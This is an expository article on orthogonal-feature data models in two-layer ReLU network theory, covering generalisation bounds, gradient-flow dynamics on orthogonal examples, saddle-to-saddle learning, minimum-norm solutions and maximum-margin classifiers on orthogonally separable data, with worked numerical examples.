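# Orthogonal-feature data models in neural network theory: what they prove about generalisation, and how far they describe real data

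## What it means for data to be orthogonal, and why theorists assume it

Two vectors are orthogonal when they are at right angles, or equivalently, when their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is zero. An orthogonal-feature data model is an artificial dataset in which the key vectors are orthogonal to one another. These may be the training examples themselves, the patterns that mark the classes, or the centres of the clusters from which the examples come. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Theorists use orthogonal datasets to prove which weights training arrives at and how it reaches them. In some cases they also prove that the trained network generalises, meaning that it gives correct outputs for examples outside the training set.

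Real photographs and sentences are not orthogonal in any obvious sense. The problems that arise when a theory assumes nothing about the data help explain why theorists accept such an artificial assumption.

### Why a guarantee has to mention the data

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network with about 1.65 million weights fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 86% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network again with the same settings. It again fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a larger network matched 95% of a million random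 labels.

This is hard to explain with classical learning theory. A classical bound limits the gap between training error and test error using a measure of how rich a set of functions the network can represent. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how closely those functions can match random labels on the given inputs. If they can match them perfectly, the measure takes its largest value and the bound allows any test error. VC dimension, the largest number of points the functions can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Uniform stability instead measures how much the training algorithm's result changes when one example changes, but it doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for the true-label and random-label runs.

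One repair is to measure the trained network and not the whole repertoire. Several groups derived bounds from the size of the trained weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these behave on five-layer networks trained to read handwritten digits. With n training examples, test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. The bounds grew, at least as fast as n^0.68. (Larger training batches made the bounds behave better.)

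They also gave an example of the failure that is simple enough to work through by hand. Each input has a few signal coordinates, identical within a class and opposite in sign between the two classes, and D coordinates of independent random noise. A single gradient step produces a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With their constants, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label. A training example's own noise adds about 32 more, because the weights include that noise vector. A new example's noise is independent of the weights and shifts the score by about 32√(n/D), or about 1 when D is 1,024 times n. So training examples score about 36 and new ones about 4, and the classifier is right on both. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier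 gets them all wrong.

The reversed dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold simultaneously for every classifier that training might return and nearly every dataset it might receive. It therefore has to cover the classifier trained on the original dataset when paired with the reversed one, which makes the bound so loose that it allows almost any error. The proof applies to bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, which include the existing techniques, but it might not apply to a truly one-sided bound.

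In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result. When the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, no formula that uses only the training set and the trained function can estimate test error to within much less than 1/8 for every algorithm and every data distribution. Every such formula fails on a large share of the possible combinations of algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable which published bounds the theorem covers. They recommend studying particular algorithms on particular distributions, where tight bounds are possible.

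Gradient descent on orthogonal data is one such combination, but orthogonality is a strong assumption. According to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), an adequate theory should assume something about the data distribution, but ideally nothing strong. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) uses less restrictive assumptions to give a lower bound on test accuracy for any network that comes close to minimising training error, given enough examples and a large enough network. Such a result covers all these networks, however training reached them, whereas orthogonal data let theorists work out which one training reaches.

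### The network and its training

Most of the theorems concern a two-layer ReLU network, which computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x).

Each of the m terms is a neuron. Its weight vector wⱼ has the same dimension as the input x, and the neuron outputs zero unless wⱼ and x have a positive inner product. The number aⱼ sets how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from the total.

The training loss is the average penalty over the n training examples. For numerical labels yᵢ the usual penalty is the squared error, (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and for labels of +1 and −1 it is often the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))). The test loss is the expected penalty on a fresh example from the same source. Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction of steepest descent. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small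 steps, because it turns training into the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ denotes the weights and L is the training loss.

How a network learns depends heavily on the size of its starting weights. Doubling every weight in the network above quadruples its output, so when the weights start large, a relatively tiny adjustment is enough to fit the labels. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. In one experiment, they generated labels from a hidden network of three neurons. The trained neurons aligned with the directions of those three when the weights started small. With large starting weights, the network fitted the data while its weights hardly moved, and in 100 dimensions its errors on new data worsened as the starting scale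 grew.

Lazy training is comparatively easy to analyse because linear models are well understood, but *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unrepresentative of practice. Feature learning, in which the weight vectors change direction substantially to match patterns in the data, is more realistic. Theorists produce it with small initialisation, which means starting all the weights close to zero. The weights then grow very slowly at first, which gives the neurons time to change direction.

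Feature learning is hard to analyse mathematically because the training examples interfere with one another. When gradient flow adjusts a neuron to fit example i, it moves the weight vector along xᵢ, which changes the neuron's inner product with every other example k in proportion to xᵢ·xₖ. If the examples are orthogonal, all these products are zero, and theorists can follow each example's effect on the weight vectors separately. Town and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that an analysis for general data distributions was still out of reach. They called orthogonality restrictive but "a useful test bed".

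### Three kinds of orthogonal dataset

The literature uses the word for several different set-ups, and a theorem about one need not hold for another.

In a dataset of orthogonal examples, every pair of training inputs is at right angles. For example, the inputs could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with labels 2, −1 and 0.5. The labels can be almost any numbers. In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) exclude only labels of zero and cases where the squares of the positive labels and the squares of the negative labels have equal sums. At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so the training set cannot have more examples than the input has coordinates. Town and colleagues ran their demonstration at that limit, with 64 points in 64 dimensions.

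In a dataset with orthogonal features, the patterns that mark the classes are at right angles to one another. Suppose class A has the pattern (3, 0, 0, 0), class B has the pattern (0, 3, 0, 0), and each example adds noise in the last two coordinates. Two examples of class A might be (3, 0, 0.5, −1) and (3, 0, −1, 0.2), whose inner product is 8.3. The inner product of the first with a class B example, (0, 3, 1, 0.4), is 0.1. Two examples of the same class are far from orthogonal because they share a pattern.

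*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with a single pattern μ. Each input is split into two patches, like pieces of an image. One patch holds μ or −μ, depending on the label, and the other holds random noise at right angles to μ. The key quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio, the length of μ divided by the typical length of the noise. Noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates has a length of about 100, so a pattern of length 10 gives a ratio of 0.1. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives each class several patterns. Part of the motivation came from experiments in which averaging the outputs of several networks raised accuracy on real images but not on Gaussian-like artificial data, which suggests that the gain comes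 from the structure of the data.

In the third kind of dataset, the examples form clusters whose centres are orthogonal or nearly so. For instance, the centres could be (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), with labels +1, +1 and −1. Each example is a centre plus a little random noise, so the first cluster might contain (2.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1). Several clusters can share a label, and the number of examples can exceed the dimension d, since only the centres need to be nearly orthogonal. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) requires the number of clusters to be small relative to d, by a margin that depends on the noise and on how far the centres are from orthogonal. For exactly orthogonal centres of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 per coordinate, its inequality allows up to 26 clusters.

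A close relative of the cluster model places its condition directly on the examples. Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The inductive bias of ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data*, introduced the term "orthogonally separable" for a dataset in which inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have zero or negative ones. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) with label +1, and (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) with label −1, satisfy this condition. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes it as meaning that every data point can itself serve as a linear separator. For example, the inner product of (2, 1) with each of the four points has the same sign as that point's label. The same is true of (1, 2), except that its inner product with (−2, 1) is zero, which puts (−2, 1) exactly on the boundary.

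Two tight clusters with orthogonal centres and opposite labels nearly meet the condition. Two such clusters with the same label violate it, because the inner products between them are around zero when they should be positive. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, use a stricter version that requires negative inner products across classes. They concede that the assumption is strong, but defend it on the grounds that exact descriptions of where the weights end up exist only for structurally simple data, and that simple real data approximately satisfy it.

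### Right angles in high dimension

When inputs have many coordinates, two independent random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. If we represent the directions as unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, which is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

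Random vectors in high dimension may therefore be nearly orthogonal, with inner products small enough for the orthogonal analysis to hold approximately. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) uses this to justify its assumption of low correlation, with exact orthogonality as the extreme case. Small cosines add up over many examples, and for random inputs the paper's theorem needs the dimension d to be of order n², where n is the number of examples. Frei and colleagues use randomness in the same way to justify near-orthogonal cluster centres.

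The 1/√d estimate depends on the vectors having no preferred direction, so it does not apply to two pictures of the same kind of object, which have a lot in common.

### Where test error comes in

Suppose every input in the earlier case of three orthogonal examples has a fourth coordinate, which is zero throughout the training set. Every update to a neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so the fourth coordinate of each weight vector keeps its initial value. If the initialisation is small, the trained network's output for the new input (0, 0, 0, 1) is therefore close to zero, whatever the correct label is. A cleverer analysis of training could not do better, because the training set contains no information about that label. In this respect, orthogonal examples with arbitrary labels are the mathematical counterpart of the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

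Orthogonal data models support theorems about optimisation, such as whether training reaches zero loss, and about implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to select some of the many solutions that fit. Boursier and colleagues prove a result of each kind. For small enough starting weights and a suitable initial spread of neurons, gradient flow fits every label, and as the starting scale shrinks to zero it selects a network whose weights have the smallest possible sum of squares. They state that they do not address what this selection implies for generalisation, which depends on the assumed true function.

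Theorists can prove something about test error only if the training and test data share a pattern. A new class A input from the earlier instance, say (3, 0, −0.2, 0.6), has inner products of about 8 and 9 with the two training examples of its class and almost zero with the example of class B. A neuron that has turned towards the class A pattern will therefore respond to this input. In the cluster model, Frei and colleagues use such shared patterns to prove that once the training loss falls below 1/n, gradient flow tends towards a network with small test error, however many neurons the network has. The number of training examples required is proportional to the number of clusters, up to logarithmic factors, because a training set that misses a cluster holds no information about it.

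In the model of Cao and colleagues, each example combines a shared pattern with noise. When there are more dimensions than examples, a classifier can fit the training set perfectly using the noise alone, but it then does no better than guessing on new data. This kind of memorisation, fitting an example through details peculiar to it, makes the training loss just as low as learning the pattern would. Whether gradient descent memorises the noise or learns the pattern depends, in this model, on the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples.

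## Orthogonal examples: how each one is fitted during training

Theorists can describe training more completely for orthogonal examples than for the other two kinds of dataset. They can work out from the starting weights which neuron will fit which examples, and in what order.

### How the examples decouple

Suppose the inputs are orthonormal, meaning orthogonal and of length 1, and the training loss is L = (1/2n)·Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Write rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the remaining error on example i, and call neuron j active on xᵢ if wⱼ·xᵢ is positive. Gradient flow then moves the neuron's weight vector according to

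dwⱼ/dt = (aⱼ/n) · Σ rᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active. The other examples drop out because the ReLU is flat there. To find out how the neuron's response to one particular example xₖ changes, take the inner product of both sides with xₖ. Every product xᵢ·xₖ with i ≠ k is zero, and xₖ·xₖ is 1, which leaves

d(wⱼ·xₖ)/dt = (aⱼ/n)·rₖ if neuron j is active on xₖ, and 0 otherwise.

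If a neuron is inactive on an example, its inner product with that example has stopped changing, so it stays inactive on it for the rest of training. Most of the results below depend on this fact. (When the inner product is exactly zero, the ReLU has no derivative, and the theorems set it to 0. Boursier and colleagues prove that with any other fixed value the equation has no solution that lasts for all time.)

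The examples still influence one another through the output weight aⱼ, which they share. It changes at the rate (1/n)·Σ rᵢ(wⱼ·xᵢ), so a neuron that is fitting a large label gains a larger output weight and then fits its other examples faster too. Because aⱼ² and the squared length of wⱼ always change at the same rate, |aⱼ| and the length of wⱼ stay equal throughout training if they start equal. Most of the theorems assume this "balanced" start. The sign of aⱼ also never changes, so each neuron stays positive or negative throughout training.

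Early in training the outputs are close to zero, so each error rᵢ is close to the label yᵢ. A positive neuron's response to an example therefore rises if the label is positive, and falls to zero and stays there if the label is negative. Positive neurons end up fitting only the positive labels, and negative neurons only the negative ones.

### From tiny weights to zero loss

Boursier and colleagues used this structure to follow training from start to finish. A small example that shows each stage has the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with labels 3, 4 and −2. One positive neuron starts out active on the first two inputs, and one negative neuron starts out active on the third. Both start with a very small length λ.

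The neurons first turn without growing much. Their targets are the label-weighted averages

D₊ = (1/n)·Σ yₖxₖ over the positive labels, and D₋ = (1/n)·Σ yₖxₖ over the negative labels.

A positive neuron that is active on all the positive examples turns towards D₊, and a negative neuron that is active on all the negative examples turns towards −D₋. In the example, D₊ is (3, 4, 0)/3, with length 5/3, and D₋ is (0, 0, −2)/3, with length 2/3. The positive neuron's first two coordinates grow at rates in the ratio 3 to 4, so the neuron soon points along (0.6, 0.8, 0).

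When λ is small, a neuron turns before it grows much. The equation for its direction does not contain its length, so turning takes about the same time for any λ. A neuron aligned with D₊ grows exponentially at a rate of ‖D₊‖ (the double bars denote length), so growing from λ to ordinary size takes a time of about ln(1/λ)/‖D₊‖, which increases without bound as λ approaches zero.

The positive neurons then grow until they fit the positive labels. If u is the sum of the squared lengths of the neurons aligned with D₊, it approximately satisfies

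du/dt = 2‖D₊‖ · (1 − u/(n‖D₊‖)) · u.

This is the logistic equation, so u grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at n‖D₊‖, which is 5 in the example. A neuron along (0.6, 0.8, 0) with squared length u outputs 0.6u on the first input and 0.8u on the second, so the errors are 0.6(5 − u) and 0.8(5 − u). They reach zero together at u = 5, where the outputs are 3 and 4.

Meanwhile, the negative neuron grows exponentially but more slowly, because D₋ is shorter. The positive neuron reaches full size at about time 0.6·ln(1/λ) and the negative neuron at about 1.5·ln(1/λ). With λ equal to one millionth, these times are about 8 and 21. The loss starts at 29/6, or about 4.8, drops to about 0.67 when the network fits the two positive labels, and then hardly changes until the negative neuron is large enough to reduce it further.

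During this plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The gradient is almost zero because the positive neuron has no error left on its examples and the negative neuron's weights are almost zero, which makes their gradient almost zero too. Training also starts close to a saddle, because all the weights are near zero. Boursier and colleagues prove that training then passes close to exactly one further saddle, and that the time spent near each saddle is proportional to ln(1/λ).

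The negative neurons then grow by the same logistic equation, with the ceiling n‖D₋‖, or 2 in the example. The positive neurons barely move, since their errors are already close to zero. In the last stage, the weights are close enough to a solution that the squared length of the gradient is at least ‖D₋‖ times the loss, assuming D₋ is the shorter of the two vectors. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so from then on it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−‖D₋‖t).

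Boursier and colleagues checked this on two data points, −0.5 with label −1 and 2 with label 1. They gave each input a second coordinate of 1, which lets the network learn an offset and also makes the two inputs orthogonal. D₊ is twice as long as D₋ for these data, so the theory predicts a ratio of 1 to 2 between the times at which the network leaves the first and second saddles. A network of 60 neurons left the first saddle after 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

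The network learned a function with two bends, although a straight line fits these two points exactly. Earlier work had conjectured that training finds a linear function whenever one fits the data. Solving for the network that the theorem predicts gives a function that bends at the two data points. It follows the straight line between them and has half the line's slope on either side.

The proof requires very small starting weights, with a threshold for λ that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With larger starting weights that were still too small to make training lazy, Boursier and colleagues saw networks converge to what looked like the same solution, but the two fitting stages overlapped and the intermediate plateau disappeared.

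### Why sharing a neuron keeps the weights small

Many networks fit the three examples perfectly. As λ shrinks to zero, the network found by gradient flow approaches the one of these with the smallest sum of squared weights, which uses the same neuron to fit the examples labelled 3 and 4.

On the examples where it is active, a neuron is a linear function with coefficient vector aⱼwⱼ. Half the squared norm of the neuron's weights, (aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)/2, is at least the length of that vector, with equality when the weights are balanced. A positive neuron that fits both positive labels needs the coefficients (3, 4, 0), which have length 5. Two separate neurons would need (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), with a total length of 7. The negative label adds 2 in either case. With balanced weights, half the squared norm is therefore 5 + 2 = 7 when the positive examples share a neuron and 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 when each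 example has its own.

For orthonormal inputs in general, the smallest possible half squared norm is n‖D₊‖ + n‖D₋‖, or equivalently

√(sum of the squared positive labels) + √(sum of the squared negative labels).

Sharing a neuron reduces the penalty by more as the number of examples grows. For a hundred examples with label 1, the penalty is 10 if one neuron fits them all and 100 if each has its own neuron.

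### How many neurons this takes

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues assumes that, at the start of training, at least one positive neuron is active on all the positive examples and at least one negative neuron is active on all the negative examples. Training cannot create such neurons, because a neuron that is inactive on an example stays inactive on it.

The number of neurons a network needs for a good chance of meeting this condition grows exponentially with the number of examples. A neuron whose weight vector has a random direction is active on each orthonormal input with probability 1/2, independently of the others. In the three-example dataset, a random neuron is positive and active on both positive examples with probability 1/8. With 50 positive examples, the probability is 2^−51.

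Fitting the data without reaching the smallest norm takes far fewer neurons. A neuron "covers" an example if it starts out active on it and its output weight has the same sign as the label. A random neuron covers a given example with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability that none of the m neurons covers it is (3/4)^m, so the probability that at least one of the n examples is left uncovered is at most n(3/4)^m. For 1,000 examples, 41 neurons bring this below 1%. For a million, 65 are enough.

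Dana and colleagues prove that a number of neurons proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient to cover every example with high probability. An example that no neuron covers can never be fitted. If its label is positive, only negative neurons can respond to it, so the output never rises above zero. If some neuron does cover an example with a positive label, at least one such neuron stays active on it, because the covering neurons' responses rise while the output is below the label, and an output at or above the label requires an active covering neuron. When every example is covered, the loss therefore falls to zero. This argument works for any starting scale, provided each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector, and it extends to weakly correlated inputs.

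Sharing also affects how fast the loss approaches zero at the end of training. If the labels have size about 1 and each neuron fits its own group of k examples, the final exponential rate is of order √k/n. It ranges from 1/n, when every example has its own neuron, to 1/√n, when each neuron fits a fixed share of the data. Dana and colleagues conjecture that random starting weights almost always give the faster rate, 1/√n. In their experiments with 1,000 to 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the measured rate fell roughly as 1/√n.

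That leaves a gap between the log n neurons needed to fit the data and the exponential number in the minimum-norm theorem. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, show that an exponential number is necessary even with weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm that pushes training towards small weights. Let n* be the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is larger. When the penalty is small and the weight vectors start in random directions, training a network of m neurons reaches the best penalised solution with probability at most m·2^(−n*), whatever the starting scale. With 50 labels of each sign and a million neurons, this is less than one in a billion.

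Weight decay leaves the neuron inactive because it pulls a negative inner product towards zero but never past it. The result also covers the minimum-norm network, which is the limit of the best penalised solution as the penalty goes to zero. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues left open how far from the minimum a network of ordinary width ends up, though they suspected it would not be far.

### Predicting which neuron activates when

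Town and colleagues answered much of that question in 2026, for small initialisation. When no single neuron covers all the positive examples, several neurons have to divide them up, and the network passes through more than one intermediate saddle. A procedure that uses only the data and the starting weights gives the order in which the neurons activate. It tracks each neuron's progress from 0 to 1, where a neuron with progress p has a length of about λ^(1−p), and it measures time in units of ln(1/λ).

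1. For each neuron that has not yet activated, list the examples that it covers and that the network has not yet fitted. The neuron's rate is the square root of the sum of their squared labels, divided by n.
2. Let every neuron's progress increase at its rate until one of them reaches 1.
3. That neuron jumps to the size at which it fits every example on its list. Remove those examples from all the other lists.
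4. Recompute the rates, keep the progress made so far, and repeat until all the lists are empty.

In the earlier example the rates are 5/3 and 2/3, which again gives activation at times 0.6 and 1.5. Neurons compete if we change the third label from −2 to +2 and the network has only two neurons, both positive. Neuron P covers the first and second examples, and neuron Q covers the second and third. P's rate is 5/3 and Q's is √20/3, about 1.49. P activates first, at time 0.6, and fits the labels 3 and 4. By then Q's progress is 0.89. Only the third example is left for Q to fit, so its rate drops to 2/3 and it activates at about 0.76. A neuron that covered only the third example would have activated at 1.5. Q activates earlier because the second example raised its rate until P fitted that example.

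Q is also active on the second example, but once P has fitted that example, the error there is close to zero and Q's response to it stops growing. Q's response to the third example keeps growing exponentially, so Q turns towards the third input before Q becomes large. Q's remaining response to the second example is about λ^0.11, so the turn is nearly complete only if λ is extremely small. When λ is one millionth, the remaining response is still about 0.2.

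The main theorem states that, as λ goes to zero, the path of the weights converges to the procedure's sequence of jumps at all times except the moments of the jumps. It requires that the neurons together cover every example and that no two cover the same set. If the labels are split evenly between the two signs, both conditions are likely to hold when the number of neurons is at least ln(n)/ln(4/3) but far below 2^(n/2). The theorem of Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion describes the special case in which one neuron covers all the positive examples and another covers all the negative ones, so the procedure makes just two jumps.

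Town and colleagues demonstrated the prediction with six neurons and 64 orthonormal inputs. They made all the labels positive because positive and negative labels produce two independent sequences of jumps, which would overlap in the plots. The weights started at e^−500, so small that the program had to store the logarithm of the scale separately. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network fitted another group of examples. The drops came at the predicted times, the first after about 507,000 steps. This is close to a rough estimate for a neuron that covers half of the examples, with labels whose squares average 1. Such a neuron has a rate of about 0.088 and would activate at around step 566,000, and the fastest of six neurons should activate somewhat earlier.

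### How large the weights become

The procedure also gives the size of the final weights, measured as half their squared norm. Each neuron that activates adds the square root of the sum of the squared labels it newly fits. Suppose there are n examples, all with label 1. The first neuron fits about half of them and adds √(n/2). The second fits about half of the rest and adds √(n/4), and so on. The total is about 2.4√n, compared with √n for a single neuron that fits every example and n for one neuron per example.

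Town and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative labels, the half squared norm is at most 5(√n₊ + √n₋) times the largest label in absolute value, with a probability that approaches 1 as n₊ and n₋ grow. If the labels are of similar size, this is within a constant factor of the minimum. (If one label is much larger than the rest, the bound can be far above the minimum.)

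The proof is difficult because the procedure chooses its neurons based on the data, so the next neuron is not random and may cover less than half of what remains. Town and colleagues therefore show that the halving holds with very high probability for any fixed order of neurons, and then for all possible orders at once. This second step weakens the guarantee, which with the constants in their proof becomes informative only at roughly 10^48 training examples, so the evidence at realistic sizes comes from experiments. These used random labels and a number of neurons proportional to log n, and both the learned norm and the minimum norm grew in proportion to √n.

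The bound also does not depend on the network's width, but width had a clear effect in the experiments. With 32 examples and tiny starting weights, the squared norm fell towards the minimum as Town and colleagues added neurons. This makes sense because a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that covers most of the examples, and such a neuron activates early. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a widely used software library, the norm instead kept increasing with width. The benefit of extra neurons in this setting therefore depends on starting the weights much closer to zero than practitioners usually do.

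### Plateaus and jumps in other networks

Researchers call this pattern of long waits and sudden drops saddle-to-saddle dynamics, or incremental learning. It is not limited to orthogonal data. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) reports that researchers first observed it in linear networks, which have no ReLU. A linear network can represent only a matrix, which it learns one component at a time, strongest first. In two-layer linear networks, a component of strength σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ, after a wait near each saddle that grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting scale (*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, 2026). In the orthogonal ReLU model, ‖D₊‖ and ‖D₋‖ take the place of σ.

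Theorists know much less about deeper ReLU networks. Bantzis and colleagues analyse only how training leaves the first saddle, where all the weights are near zero, and they conjecture that further saddles follow. The time training takes to leave the first saddle depends on depth. With two layers, the weights grow exponentially, so halving the starting weights adds a fixed amount to this time. With three layers, the relative growth rate is proportional to the size of the weights, so halving the starting weights doubles the time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Town and colleagues proved it for two-layer ReLU networks trained on orthogonal data.

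The proof relies partly on each neuron keeping its direction while it grows large. With correlated inputs, neurons can change direction as they grow.

### What a small norm implies for new inputs

None of these theorems assumes a distribution of test data, so none bounds test error. Town and colleagues' bound holds for any labels of bounded size, including random ones, so a norm of order √n is not evidence that the network has learned a real pattern.

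On the three-example dataset with labels 3, 4 and −2, training with small λ finds the function max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂) − max(0, 2x₃), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the coordinates of the input. A network with one neuron per example, which computes 3·max(0, x₁) + 4·max(0, x₂) − 2·max(0, x₃), also fits the data, as does the linear function 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2x₃. All three agree on the training inputs, but on the new input (1, −1, 0) they give 0, 3 and −1. The first network has a smaller norm than the second, but whether its function is the closest of the three to the true function depends on how the labels were generated.

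## Orthogonal classes: which classifier training selects

Training with squared error ends when every output equals its label, but training a classifier with the logistic loss has no such end point. With labels of +1 and −1, a network classifies example i correctly when yᵢf(xᵢ) is positive, but the loss log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) stays above zero however large the output becomes. Once a two-layer network classifies the whole training set correctly, doubling all its weights quadruples every output and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction (their sizes relative to one another) can converge. The direction alone determines the predicted labels, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any output.

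### The margin

The margin of a linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1 is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training set. If the classifier classifies every training example correctly, this is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. The maximum-margin classifier makes that distance as large as possible.

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the margin for networks. This normalised margin is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the squared weights. Maximising it means finding the weights with the smallest sum of squares for which every yᵢf(xᵢ) is at least 1. The maximum-margin network is thus the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm network in regression.

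Training tends to increase the margin because the logistic loss on example i is about exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) when yᵢf(xᵢ) is large. An example with yᵢf(xᵢ) = 10 therefore has about seven times the loss of one with yᵢf(xᵢ) = 12. The examples with the smallest values dominate the gradient, so training mostly raises those values.

A general theorem shows that once the average loss falls below (ln 2)/n, gradient flow drives it to zero and the direction of the weights converges to a "KKT point" of the margin problem. The loss can be that low only if the network classifies every example correctly. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum but need not be the maximum. When the data are orthogonally separable, theorists can determine exactly which direction training reaches.

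### How the neurons divide between the classes

In orthogonally separable data, inner products are positive within a class and zero or negative between classes. Gradient flow moves the weight vector of a positive neuron (one with a positive output weight) towards the positive examples on which it is active and away from the negative ones. These movements never lower the neuron's inner product with any positive example and never raise it with any negative example. A positive neuron that starts active on at least one positive example therefore stays active on it, becomes active on the rest of the class and switches off on the other class. The same holds for negative neurons with the classes swapped.

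This differs greatly from the case of orthogonal examples, where a neuron that starts out inactive on an example can never fit it. For both classes to have neurons, *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* requires at least one positive neuron to start out active on some positive example and at least one negative neuron to start out active on some negative example. A random neuron has the right sign and is active on a given example with probability 1/4, so with 20 neurons the condition fails with probability at most 2(3/4)²⁰, about 0.6%. This bound does not depend on the number of examples, whereas the minimum-norm theorem for orthogonal examples needs a width exponential in that number.

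After this early phase, each neuron responds to only one class and behaves linearly on it, so the network trains as two separate linear networks, one per class. Phuong and Lampert then use existing results on linear networks to show that all the positive neurons converge to the direction of w₊, the shortest vector whose inner product with every positive example is at least 1. Likewise, all the negative neurons converge to the direction of w₋, defined in the same way from the negative examples. Neurons that have switched off on all the data keep their tiny weights, which become negligible as the others grow.

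The theorem assumes a small, balanced initialisation. It also requires, as a technical condition, that the examples attaining equality for w₊ span the whole space, and likewise for w₋. Phuong and Lampert relaxed the technical assumptions in an experiment with 100 neurons and 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The trained weight vectors lay close to a two-dimensional subspace, and most had a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted direction. A four-layer network gave similar results, although no theorem covers it.

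According to Lyu and colleagues, every KKT point in this setting has the largest possible margin, but this is not true in general. For leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons keep a small slope for negative inputs, they prove that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier whose margin is smaller than the largest possible.

### Four points in the plane

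Let the positive examples be (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the negative examples (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The inner product is 3 for the positive pair, 8 for the negative pair and at most −1 for any pair from different classes.

While the weights are small, the positive neurons turn towards the sum of the positive inputs, (4, 2), about 27 degrees above the horizontal axis. A unit vector in this direction has an inner product of about 2.7 with one positive example and 1.8 with the other, (1, 2). As the neurons grow, (1, 2) therefore has the larger loss and pulls them upwards until they settle at 45 degrees, where both inner products are about 2.1. The negative neurons turn towards (−6, 0) and stay there, because both negative examples have the same inner product with that direction.

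Min, Zhu and Vidal also derive the relative sizes of the two groups, which give both classes the same margin. For these four points the trained function is proportional to

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁).

Wherever this function isn't zero, it has the same sign as 2x₁ + x₂, so its decision boundary on the upper left is a straight line. On the lower right, neither group is active in a 45-degree wedge that contains, for example, (1, −2). The output there is zero relative to the size of the weights, so the network has in effect learned nothing about these inputs.

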